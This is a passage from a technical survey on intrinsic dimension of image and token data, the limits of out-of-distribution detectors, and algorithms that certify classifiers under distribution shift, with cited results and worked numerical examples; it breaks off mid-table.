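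For d = 26, a published estimate for CIFAR-10, 50,000 samples give an error of about 0.54, again ignoring constants. Reaching 0.1 takes about 10¹⁵ samples. These figures show how fast the requirement grows, but they are not forecasts, because the theorem holds only for sufficiently large n. One condition in the proof would require about 10⁴¹ samples at d = 26, also ignoring constants.

Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, measured how the error shrinks on images with known geometry. Their main test used 64 by 64 images of simple shapes that varied in one to four ways, such as size, rotation and position. They fitted surfaces to growing training sets and recorded the largest distance from a true image to the fitted surface. When they fitted flat patches, the error fell roughly as (log n/n)^(1/d), which is slower than the best possible rate, and a neural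 network did no better. At d = 26, that slower rate would raise the number of samples required from 10¹⁵ to about 6 × 10²⁷.

### How many dimensions do images have?

The sample sizes depend heavily on d, so it matters where the 26 comes from. It is the highest of four estimates for CIFAR-10 by Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their method measures how quickly neighbours accumulate around a picture. On a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number of samples inside it by about 2^d. If T_j is the distance from a picture to its j-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate is

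d = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹, summed over j = 1 to k − 1

and they combine the local estimates into one number for the dataset. With k between 3 and 20, they obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. As a check, they used a picture generator with ten adjustable numbers, and the estimates settled around 10.

That check does not show that the method works at higher dimensions, and later work indicates that it fails there. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) used artificial pictures with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. The nearest-neighbour method estimated their dimension at between 34 and 40.

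Stanczuk and colleagues' own method gave 98 and 100. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. For a slightly noisy picture, the model's correction points back to the surface, at right angles to it. They collect many corrections around one picture, count the independent directions among them, and subtract that count from the number of pixels. On MNIST, they obtained 66 for the digit 1 and up to 152 for the digit 9, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 to 14 for the whole collection. Nobody knows the true value for MNIST, but when they compressed the digits to a fixed number of values and reconstructed them, the reconstructions kept improving as that number rose well beyond 14, and levelled off near the higher estimate.

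*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) shows that the estimated dimension can depend heavily on the method. For images of the digit 1, seven of eight methods gave between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. The 85 is weak support for a higher dimension, because the same method gave 26 for pictures of a sculpted face that varied in only three ways. The agreement among the other seven is not very reassuring either, because Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate the dimension more severely as the true value rises.

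The table applies the rate for a surface with a boundary to several of these estimates, ignoring constants.

| Assumed d | Basis | Error with 50,000 samples | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | MNIST, highest value from Pope and colleagues | 0.30 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 26 | CIFAR-10, highest value from Pope and colleagues | 0.54 | 10¹⁵ |
| 43 | ImageNet, highest value from Pope and colleagues | 0.68 | 5 × 10²³ |
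| 152 | MNIST digit 9, from Stanczuk and colleagues | 0.90 | 6 × 10⁷⁸ |

Two estimates for the same handwritten digits thus imply sample counts that differ by about 70 orders of magnitude. The nearest-neighbour figures are probably too low, so 10¹⁵ is probably an underestimate for CIFAR-10.

Measuring the dimension of a network's internal features instead of the input pixels has the same problem. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, so they cannot stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer prove that such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. Yet the standard estimators report a rise through the early layers of many image and language models. In the language models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, all neighbours moved apart by similar amounts in those layers. This pushed the ratios T_k/T_j towards 1 and raised the estimates, which therefore did not reflect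 even relative changes in the true dimension.

### Tests of the manifold hypothesis on images

Dimension estimators assume that the data lie on a smooth surface, so a low estimate does not prove that one exists. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their datasets resemble samples from a manifold.

The evidence suggests that image data has some low-dimensional structure but does not lie on a single smooth surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) proposes that the support, the region the data covers, consists of separate pieces, each with its own dimension. In common image datasets, it finds that the support appears to be disconnected and that the estimated dimension varies between the pieces. Photographs of frogs and of ships, for instance, might form two separate surfaces.

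*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also finds that the dimension varies, and concludes that real data may not obey one overall limit. A modest test in the paper did support the hypothesis. When the researchers shrank the images, the number of pixels fell faster than the estimated dimension for some datasets, as one would expect if the dimension reflected the content of the pictures more than their format.

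A narrower dataset can look simpler. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a collection of low-light video, reports that its clean frames lie on a low-dimensional manifold, with no sign of separate pieces. The manifold's estimated dimension is lower than those of standard image datasets, as expected given how similar neighbouring video frames are.

*Testing the variety hypothesis* (2025) notes that real datasets often contain singularities, such as points where surfaces cross or come to a sharp tip. To allow for these, it replaces smooth surfaces with varieties, the solution sets of polynomial equations. Its main theorem concerns a test for deciding from samples whether some variety of limited degree fits the data well or no variety of half that degree does. Using varieties widens the range of shapes that can be tested for, but gives up the smoothness on which the faster error rates depend.

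### Tests on language-model tokens

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the embeddings in four open models form a smooth surface. They explain that an earlier test by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan was unusable in practice because it did not give the values of key constants.

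For each token, they counted how many others lay within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth surface, the slope equals the dimension and stays the same as r grows, as long as r is smaller than the reach. A significant change of slope counts against the hypothesis, while no change leaves the question open. The numbers of tokens that failed the test were:

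| Model | Tokens | Tokens that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

About one token in a thousand failed, which is the rate expected by chance at the test's threshold of 0.001. But the smallest p-value in each model was below one in a million after correction for the number of tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the clearest failures. A single true failure rules out a surface that is smooth at every point. Robinson and colleagues point out that a failure could also mean the surface bends very sharply near that token, because they could only estimate the reach.

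The stronger evidence is that the local dimension varies widely. At small radii in GPT2, a quarter of tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter had 531 or more. A surface with the same dimension everywhere could not produce that spread unless the estimates were very poor.

Schulte and Rügamer make the simpler objection that a vocabulary is a finite set of points, and a finite set has dimension zero by the standard definitions. The same applies to texts of limited length. GPT2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full-length sequences, but these are still separate points with no surface between them. A smooth surface could at best be a convenient approximation of where embeddings cluster. For text, the support is a list of possible sequences, and geometry does not determine which ones belong on it.

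### Worst cases and particular data

Models learn from far fewer examples than these rates suggest. ImageNet classifiers, for example, do well with about a million training pictures, far fewer than the 5 × 10²³ in the table. This is possible because accuracy is an average over likely inputs, while the Hausdorff distance depends on the worst point. A classifier can also distinguish a frog from a ship without estimating where the data end.

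Minimax rates also describe the hardest distribution in a class, and a particular dataset may be much easier. Pope and colleagues found signs of this with generated pictures of two dog breeds. Classifiers needed more training examples as the pictures' intrinsic dimension rose from 16 to 128, but hardly any more as the pictures grew from 16 to 256 pixels a side.

Stronger structure in the data can reduce the number of samples needed. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) approximates collections of real images by a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, each confined to a flat, low-dimensional piece. Without noise, d + 1 points in general position are enough to determine a flat piece of dimension d. For d = 26, that is 27 points instead of 10¹⁵. These points show which directions the data vary in, but a flat piece extends forever, so finding the edges of the data within it is still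 a 26-dimensional problem.

A developer also has to know that the helpful structure is present. Koulakis and Seibold note that quantities such as curvature and reach are rarely observable in realistic data, so developers can rarely check the constants in the guarantees. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, examines what noisy measurements can establish without assuming a surface in advance. Any conclusion about the whole support requires assuming, on grounds other than the data, that each part of it has at least some minimum probability. Without that assumption, a developer can use fresh validation samples to certify only that most of the probability lies near a proposed surface.

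That weaker certificate is easy to obtain. If 10,000 new draws all land inside a region that a developer fixed beforehand, then with 95% confidence the region misses at most 0.03% of the probability. Like the margin on a test score, this bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it does not depend on the region's shape either. But the test cannot measure how much a region wrongly includes, because none of the draws come from outside the distribution. The set of all possible pixel arrays, for example, would pass it perfectly.

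## Can a detector tell whether an input belongs to the training distribution?

Researchers have built many programs, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, that judge whether an input resembles the training data. A developer might not need a description of that data if a detector could serve as the model's precondition, with callers using the model's answer only when the detector accepts the input. Existing detectors reject most inputs that are clearly unlike the training data, but often accept inputs that differ from it in less obvious ways. Mathematical results also show that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. Even a perfect detector would miss the model's errors on familiar inputs.

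### How researchers score detectors

A detector gives each input x a score s(x), which should be higher for familiar inputs, and rejects the input if the score is below a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half:

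AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ · P(s(x) = s(x′))

Here x is drawn from the training distribution and x′ from a chosen OOD distribution. A detector that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

The AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. For a single threshold, researchers often report the FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Both measures require a set of OOD inputs, so they only show how well a detector separates the training data from that set.

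### Three families of detector

The simplest detectors use a classifier's outputs. The final layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, f_1 to f_K, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. The detector's score is the largest of them:

s(x) = max over k of exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

One method scores an input by the classifier's largest softmax probability, which is the exponential of the largest output divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the outputs. It assumes that a classifier will be less certain about unfamiliar inputs, so a low score suggests that an input is unfamiliar. With three classes, outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.94, while outputs of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 give 0.39. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the method as a baseline in 2016, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection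 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still describe it as highly competitive. The score depends only on the differences between outputs, so 14, 11 and 10 also give 0.94. A variant called the energy score takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, so it also reflects the overall size of the outputs. It is 4.1 for outputs of 4, 1 and 0, and 14.1 for outputs of 14, 11 and 10.

A second family measures distances between features, which are the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. The best-known method uses the Mahalanobis distance. A developer runs the training images through the network, records the features φ(x) of each image, and averages them within each class c to get a centre μ_c. The developer also computes a covariance matrix V, which describes how much the features vary around these centres and how they vary together. The score of a new input is minus its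 distance to the nearest centre:

s(x) = −min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives less weight to a shift in a feature that normally varies a lot. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, a shift of 3 adds 9 to the distance in the first feature but only 0.09 in the second. The score can also depend strongly on the length (Euclidean norm) of the feature vector, in which case the detector accepts some unfamiliar images whose vectors are short. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that rescaling every vector to the same length catches many of these images.

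Neither family is better in every case. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives results for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. On nature photographs from iNaturalist, the softmax score had an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 63.7% for the plain Mahalanobis score. On close-up pictures of textures, the Mahalanobis score did better, with 89.8% compared with 82.4% for the softmax score.

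The third family does not need a classifier. A developer trains a generative model to estimate the density p(x) of inputs, and the detector rejects inputs with low estimated density. Early results were poor, although this looks like the most direct way to test membership. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, could give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

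### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong thing, because an input can be unfamiliar without producing unusual features or uncertain outputs. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of such pictures correctly. When they used the Mahalanobis score to detect pictures of dogs, which the network had never seen, the AUROC was only 0.537. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because separating cats from planes and trucks does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

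Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem a better score could fix by training a detector on examples of the OOD images it would have to identify, which no real detector would have. For each pairing of four ImageNet classifiers with three collections of OOD images, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and OOD images. When tested on new images from the same two sources, the oracle still could not fully separate the harder collections from the familiar images. Separation improved only slowly with larger networks. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000.

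Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any method based on the same features, but strictly the limit applies only to linear methods, and a more flexible oracle might do better. Lee and Kang (2026) provide some evidence in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that the difference is small. When they fitted detectors to OOD images from several other collections, a neural network did about as well as a linear method using the same features.

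Real detectors also did worse than the oracle because they had no way to select the most useful features. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated a given OOD collection from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others. A developer therefore cannot choose the right features without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

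Lee and Kang measured the cost of not knowing. They fitted a linear detector to the features of familiar and OOD images, and tested it on new images in two ways. In one test, the OOD images came from a collection used in fitting. In the other, they came from a collection that the detector had never seen. For comparison, they used a score based only on distances to the class centres, which needs no OOD images at all. The average AUROCs, in per cent, were:

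| Training data of the classifier | Fitted detector, OOD collection seen | Fitted detector, OOD collection unseen | No OOD images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.91 | 91.65 | 89.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 80.84 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on unseen collections than the score that used no OOD images. It had mostly learned to recognise particular collections, but testing it on new images from those collections would have made it look very good. Lee and Kang found no such problem with the common practice of using OOD images only to choose a single constant.

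Detectors based on a classifier's outputs can also fail because a classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and certain about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures, which the models labeled confidently. Across 14 models, the scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

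Researchers have proposed several remedies, which Li and colleagues also tested:

- **Adding an "anything else" class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.
- **Training the classifier to be uncertain on a set of extra images.** This improved detection of most new classes. However, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes by more than 10%.
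- **Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters.** One way is to train several models and see where they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with a simple final layer, detection did get worse with more data.

The objection to the third remedy applies to models trained on unlimited data, and practical models may be far from that point. D'Amour and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with different seeds, and these disagreed far more often on ObjectNet photographs than on ordinary test images. Disagreement between models can therefore still be a useful warning sign, even after training on more than a million pictures.

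### Why a perfect density estimate would not be enough

Generative models avoid the problem of missing features because they learn about the whole input, but better density estimates would not necessarily prevent their failures. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that even the true density can give misleading answers, because it depends on the format used to record the inputs.

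Suppose a sensor reading X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no reading stands out. Now suppose another device records the same quantity as Y = X². The two devices carry the same information, since anyone can recover X by taking the square root. But squaring pushes small readings together and spreads large ones apart. To find the new density, divide the old density by the slope of the function, which is 2x:

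p_Y(x²) = p_X(x) / (2x) = 1/(2x)

- A reading of x = 0.1 becomes 0.01, where the density is 1/0.2 = 5.
- A reading of x = 0.9 becomes 0.81, where the density is 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

The second reading now looks one-ninth as likely as the first, although nothing about the sensor's surroundings has changed. A detector that rejects the 5% of Y values with the lowest density would reject every reading of X above 0.95. If the device recorded (1 − X)² instead, the same rule would reject every reading below 0.05.

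The same thing happens when inputs have many dimensions, except that the determinant of a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of format can produce any ranking of inputs by density. Even if the data must follow a standard bell-shaped distribution in two or more dimensions, some change of format keeps that distribution exactly the same but swaps the densities of an ordinary input and an anomaly.

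Ordinary picture formats are somewhat arbitrary, even though nobody designs them to fool a detector. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, manufacturers tune cameras for different purposes, and software changes the contrast and size of pictures. The argument does not apply directly to whole-number data, because relabeling the pixel values does not change the probability of one exact picture. But choices such as how finely to round the values, or how to split text into tokens, can still change which inputs look improbable.

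An input can also have a high density without resembling the data. Consider 3,072 independent values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at an ordinary draw. But draws are nearly always about √3,072, or 55.4, away from that centre, and fewer than one in a trillion is within 50. A small region around the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability, despite its high density. A density detector would still score the centre as the most familiar input possible.

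Nalisnick and colleagues responded by testing for typicality. A distribution's typical set consists of inputs whose log density is close to the average log density of its draws. For a tolerance ε, the test accepts x if

|log p(x) − E[log p(X)]| ≤ ε

This test correctly rejects the centre of the bell-shaped distribution, because the density there is far too high. But it accepts an input with one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros, which is the right distance from the centre but looks nothing like an ordinary draw. The test also depends on how inputs are represented. Le Lan and Dinh note that a reversible change of representation can make a wide class of distributions uniform. Every input in the range then has the same density and passes.

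The ratio p_out/p_in, where p_in is the density of familiar inputs and p_out the density of unfamiliar ones, does not depend on format, because a change of format divides both densities by the same number. By Bayes' rule, this ratio and the share of unfamiliar inputs in deployment determine the probability that an input is unfamiliar. The ratio is difficult to use because someone has to supply p_out.

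An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the best detector depends on p_out. Familiar inputs are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution centred on 2. The best detector treats larger numbers as less familiar and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar inputs gets only 0.86, because it rates −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs are instead centred on −2, the first detector's AUROC falls to 0.08, far worse than guessing. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them can show which detector to use.

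Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real images. They fitted a density to the features of ImageNet pictures, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of out-of-distribution images steadily improved.

### When detection is provably possible

These examples leave open whether some cleverer method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the question in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper. In their setup, a learner sees only draws from the training distribution and then has to sort a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. They call detection learnable for a set of possible situations if one method works for all of them, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows.

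Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the situations include every possible pair of distributions. The difficulty arises when both distributions can produce the same input. The better decision then depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. The AUROC avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. But detection is still not learnable by that measure, because different OOD distributions can require opposite rankings, as in the example with −2 and 2.

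Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when the training distribution and the out-of-distribution data have disjoint supports, so that no input belongs to both. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital pictures meet that condition. A learner could accept the pictures it has already seen and reject all others. This would eventually work, but in the worst case it would need roughly as many training pictures as there are possible pictures, a number with hundreds of thousands of digits.

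*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the result by showing that disjoint supports are not enough even when the detector can be any function, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many distributions.

Suppose the training temperatures in one greenhouse are spread evenly between 5 and 40 degrees, and all OOD temperatures are above 45. A good detector should accept new readings between 5 and 40. In a second greenhouse, the training temperatures always come from a fixed list of a billion exact values in that range, and the OOD temperatures come from another list of a billion values between them, so the supports are disjoint here too. A thousand training readings would look the same in both greenhouses, since even readings from the list would almost certainly contain no repeats. If the detector accepts new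 readings between 5 and 40, it will accept nearly every OOD reading in the second greenhouse. If it rejects them, it will reject nearly every new reading from the training distribution in the first. Collecting more readings does not help, because the lists could be longer still.

Real temperatures do not behave like this, which suggests that reasonable assumptions could make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri work out which ones do. They distinguish between two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the learner always finishes with a good detector, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. In the stronger kind, one sample size is enough for every distribution that meets the assumptions. For inputs with two or more dimensions, their results are:

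| Assumption | Can the learner eventually succeed? | Is there one sample size that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports separated by more than a known distance | Yes | Yes, if the training support also has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the training support also has a known maximum width |
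| Disjoint supports, and the training support is convex | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, a convex training support, and a training distribution with a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

If the supports of the familiar and OOD distributions are more than a distance τ apart, the learner can use Devroye and Wise's union of balls, accepting any input within τ of a training example. No OOD input is that close to a training example, so the detector never accepts one. It only needs enough examples for the balls to cover most familiar inputs.

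A smooth density, meaning one that cannot change by more than a known amount over a given distance, has a similar effect. If the training density is smooth, it falls gradually to zero at the edge of its support, so only a small share of familiar inputs can be near the edge. The learner can then estimate the density and accept only regions where it is high enough.

Convexity doesn't guarantee that the convex hull of a sample will contain most new draws, because most of the probability can lie on the boundary. If 99% of draws come from the rim of a disc, the convex hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so it misses nearly every new draw from the rim.

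Garov and Chaudhuri present their results as more encouraging than earlier theory, and in principle they are, but the required sample sizes can still be too large to be practical. Covering a ball of radius 1 with balls of radius 0.5 takes at least 2^D examples, where D is the number of dimensions. That is 8 for three measured quantities but about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. If the pictures lie on a surface with only 26 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 67 million. The developer also has to know the separation or the smoothness in advance, and cannot learn from the training data how far away the OOD inputs will be.

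### Why detectors do well on many benchmarks

Detectors often work. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 97.43% and an FPR95 of 14.04% for a detector called InterNeg. The in-distribution images came from ImageNet, and the out-of-distribution images came from four standard collections of nature photographs, scenes, places and textures.

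These figures are good, but a user could still find the detector frustrating. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 images in deployment are OOD. At the 95% threshold, the detector would reject about 86 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

Benchmarks also resemble the cases in which the theory allows detection. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), researchers typically choose OOD collections that share no classes with the training data. In "far-OOD" benchmarks, such as handwritten digits tested against photographs of objects, the images also differ in style. Fang and colleagues model far-OOD benchmarks as cases where a gap separates the supports of the two distributions, and prove that detection is then learnable under suitable conditions. Pixel values are bounded, so the training support has a known maximum width.

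The benchmarks match the theorems' assumptions only approximately. Nobody has to measure the gap between the supports before using a benchmark, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the supports overlap. The training sets are also far smaller than the worst-case sample sizes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed because the benchmarks have helpful properties and do not present the worst case. A benchmark tests a detector on a few fixed OOD collections, whereas the theorems require it to work for every distribution that meets their assumptions.

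Results are much weaker on "near-OOD" benchmarks, where unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. On a widely used set of these, Xu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 82.20% and accepted 65.43% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs between about 69% and 77% on SSB-hard, an especially difficult collection in that set, for four detectors using a ResNet-50 classifier. Fang and colleagues say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlapping distributions, in which case their impossibility results could apply. They describe the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question.

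InterNeg's success also depends on information from outside the training data. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to match pictures with their descriptions. A developer gives the detector the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a few example images of each. The detector then selects 2,000 other words and phrases from a dictionary database that match the example images poorly. A new picture gets a high score if it matches the class names much better than it matches the other words. During use, the detector also adds examples of what to reject, based on pictures it has rejected with high confidence.

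The detector tests whether a picture shows one of 1,000 named things, not whether it belongs to CLIP's own training distribution. CLIP's 400 million training pairs came from the internet and probably include plenty of plants, rooms and textures, so many of the OOD pictures would be ordinary for CLIP. To use the detector, a developer must already have a written list of what the component should recognise.

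## Can deployment inputs be certified without describing the valid range?

Deployment inputs can be certified without a description of the valid range, but only under strict conditions. Some learning algorithms take a batch of unlabelled inputs from the setting where a component will be deployed, and return either a classifier with a proven limit on its error there or no classifier. The developer has to know what kind of rule produces the correct answers and, for an efficient algorithm, what kind of distribution the training inputs have. The impossibility results for detectors do not rule this out, because they concern algorithms that use only training data. Conformal prediction instead puts a margin of error around the answers of any model, but its guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the old ones.

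### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined the task for yes/no classifiers. A learner receives labelled examples with inputs from a training distribution P, and unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution Q. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. If f is the correct rule, ε the tolerated error rate and δ a small failure probability, the learner must meet two conditions:

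- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from Q.
- **Completeness:** if Q is the same as P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without the second condition, a learner could succeed by always rejecting. The definition assumes nothing about Q, but it allows the learner to reject when the change from P to Q is harmless. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, also study a tolerant version, in which the learner must accept small differences between P and Q.

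The learner only has to show that a low training error carries over to the deployment distribution Q. This can take fewer samples than checking directly that Q is the same as the training distribution P, which can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension. The learner can't measure its error on Q because it has no labels from deployment.

### Comparing moments

One way to do this is to compare moments, which are averages of products of input values. In a greenhouse, the average temperature is a moment of degree 1, and the average of temperature times humidity is a moment of degree 2. Suppose the correct rule is a halfspace, meaning that it adds up the inputs with fixed weights and answers +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. For a chosen degree k, the algorithm then works as follows:

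1. Compute the moments of the deployment batch up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from the same moment of P.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial g of degree k to the training labels by least squares.
4. Accept, and return the classifier that answers with the sign of g.

We can see why passing the test is enough by bounding the error rate. Whenever g has the wrong sign, g(x) and f(x) differ by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average of (g − f)². If f were a polynomial of degree k, (g − f)² would be a polynomial of degree 2k, and its average would be a weighted sum of the moments that the algorithm has compared. A small average in training would then mean a small average in deployment.

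A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1, so it is not a polynomial. Klivans and colleagues get around this with two polynomials that sandwich it, so that g_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ g_high(x) for every x, with a small average squared gap under P. It follows that

(g − f)² ≤ 2(g − g_low)² + 2(g_high − g_low)²

Both terms on the right involve only polynomials and are small on average in training, so they are also small in deployment. The algorithm never has to find g_low and g_high, since the proof only needs them to exist. The inequality holds at every input, so the proof needs no assumption about where the deployment inputs lie.

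The test can accept a batch that looks very different from the training data. Suppose the component has one input and P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A faulty sensor returns 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The moments of its readings match those of P up to degree 5, so the batch passes the test for k = 2. Accepting it is fine if quadratics sandwich the correct rule tightly enough. If the rule needs k = 3, the algorithm also compares the sixth moments and rejects the batch, because its sixth moment is 9 and that of P is 15.

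With k = 2, the number of moments grows from about 4.6 million for 100 input values to about 3.7 trillion for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. For halfspaces and normally distributed training inputs, the running time is roughly D to the power 1/ε², where D is the number of input values and ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, the exponent is about 100.

A faster test exists for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. In two dimensions, suppose the training data fix the angle of the boundary to within 1 degree. All the remaining candidates agree except inside two narrow wedges, so if 1% of the deployment batch falls in the wedges, the error on that batch is at most 1%. If 30% does, the learner rejects the batch. The test runs in time polynomial in D and 1/ε. It fails for very lopsided halfspaces, where nearly all training examples have the same label and the direction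 of the boundary remains unknown. For these, Klivans and colleagues use moments to show that nearly all the deployment inputs will have that label too.

Some kinds of rule take too many samples to learn this way. One example is monotone rules on yes/no inputs, where changing an input from no to yes can never change the answer from yes to no. For an error rate of 10%, any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04·D) training or deployment samples once D is large.

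### Changes that unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

So far, one rule in a known class has been exactly right both in training and in deployment. To relax this, theorists use a quantity λ, the smallest possible sum of a single rule's training error and deployment error. The usual guarantee then limits the deployment error to

λ + opt + ε

where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of inputs in both places, λ is 10% and opt is 5%, so the guarantee is 15% plus ε. That is weak, because ordinary learning would guarantee 5% plus ε if nothing had changed. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces the training goal with a stricter one that removes opt and brings the limit down to 10% plus ε in this example.

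The larger problem is that nobody can generally estimate λ without deployment labels. Suppose the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, but every correct answer is reversed. The learner receives the same data as if nothing had changed. The completeness condition requires it to usually accept, and its classifier will then be wrong almost everywhere. Real changes are less extreme, but a change in the law, for example, could change the correct labels for a classifier of illegal images.

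### The extension to neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to number-valued rules that neural networks can express. Its fastest algorithms assume that the training inputs lie within a ball of radius 1 and that their distribution is hypercontractive, meaning roughly that rare inputs do not dominate the averages of polynomials. Slower versions allow unbounded training inputs if very large values are rare enough. The correct outputs must not exceed some size M in training or deployment, though a weaker limit on their moments is also enough. None of the algorithms assumes anything about the deployment inputs.

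The running times for bounded training inputs are below. A sigmoid unit applies a smooth S-shaped function to a weighted sum, a ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero, and a 1-Lipschitz unit never changes its output by more than its input changes. Here t is the depth and m is the number of units in the first hidden layer.

| Network that expresses the rule | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | polynomial in D, M and 1/ε |
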